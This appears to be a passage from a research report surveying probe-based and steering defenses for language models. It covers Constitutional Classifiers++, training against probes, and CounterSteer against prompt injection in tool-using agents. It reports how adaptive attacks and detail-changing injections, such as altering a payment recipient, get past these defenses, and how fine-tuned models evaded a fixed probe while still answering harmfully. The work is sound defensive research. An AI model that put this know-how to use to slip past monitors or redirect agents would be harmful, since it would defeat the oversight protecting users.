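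No method of combining the scores reliably detected the rewritten attacks. The window probe missed 42.5% of them and 26.3% of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They studied only prompts and left the model's answers to later work.

#### A trigger that asks for a second opinion

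*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Anthropic's Claude models that reads every layer at every token, including the answer's tokens. The probe is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Their training labels covered whole conversations, but the probe scores each token, and a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. They therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so that a low score on a harmless opening was barely penalized. They also averaged scores over 16 neighboring tokens. With both changes and a probe reading all layers, about 1.4% of a stored set of red-team jailbreaks got through. Every version that read fewer layers did worse.

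When the probe's score passes its threshold, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, a separate language model that reads the text. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Over a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so roughly 1 in 110 escalations would have ended in a refusal. This eases the base-rate problem, because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing time and the user never notices it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute.

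The second classifier also reduces the problem of correlated errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. If an input lowers the probe's score, a separate model that doesn't share the probe's activations may still flag it as harmful.

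Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the complete system and found one serious vulnerability. No single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system has been tested much more than any other defense in this report, but the result doesn't prove that adding the probe made it more robust. Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in the previous version, which had no probe, in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two.

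### Doing without a trigger

A defender can use a probe during training instead, so the model needs no trigger at inference. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took models that complied with harmful requests and fine-tuned them to lower a probe's harm score. When the probe was fixed, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary, but their answers stayed harmful. Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmful answers, and a newly trained probe could still detect harm afterward.

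The fixed probe failed without an attacker because training produced the same mismatch between the score and the behavior that an attacker looks for. The successful models rarely refused and often answered a harmless version of the question instead, for example by giving a recipe for a "bomb" of flavor.

The other option is to steer every input, but this made models refuse most harmless requests in the tests described earlier. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) made always-on steering practical for a different problem, prompt injection against AI agents that read emails and web pages through tools. It subtracts a fixed vector from the activation of every token that came from a tool, as the model reads that token. The vector comes from pairs of cases that differ in whether the model followed a hidden instruction. Because no detector decides when to steer, an attacker has no trigger score to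 lower.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, Russinovich measured how often injections took control of the agent and how many ordinary tasks each model completed with the defense, as a share of the number it completed without it.

| Model | Compromised, no defense | Compromised, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
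| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

The defense reduces an agent's performance only slightly, for two reasons that do not carry over to harmful requests. The software running the agent knows which tokens came from a tool, so the defense can leave the user's own words alone. An agent can also usually do its job without obeying instructions in a web page, whereas a chat model that treats every request as suspect becomes useless. Even for agents, the loss grows when the model has to reason about the steered text. When test questions were placed inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b's scores fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following detailed instructions.

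Even with the trigger removed, an attacker who adapted to the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67.3% without a defense, and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, down from 73.0%. The steering strength is fixed, so an injection can still succeed if the steering is too weak to cancel its effect. Another defense, AGRI, inserts text into the model's reasoning when a probe fires. It did slightly better against the same attacker on gpt-oss-20b, at 14.3%, but kept only 78.0% of ordinary tasks working. In many of its failures, the probe fired but the model followed the injection anyway.

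CounterSteer was weakest against injections that keep the agent's action but change one detail, such as the recipient of a payment. A search over different wordings defeated it in 13 of 18 such cases. Probes on the injected text predicted whether the model would adopt the false detail at close to chance (AUC 0.527). At the point where the model wrote the detail into its tool call, the AUC was 0.824 to 0.903.

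A trigger that reads only the prompt may have nothing to detect in this kind of attack, however many layers it covers. Steering at the moment of writing made little difference, since 4 of 65 attacks succeeded with it and 5 of 65 without it. Russinovich recommends also checking, outside the model, where each value in a tool call came from.
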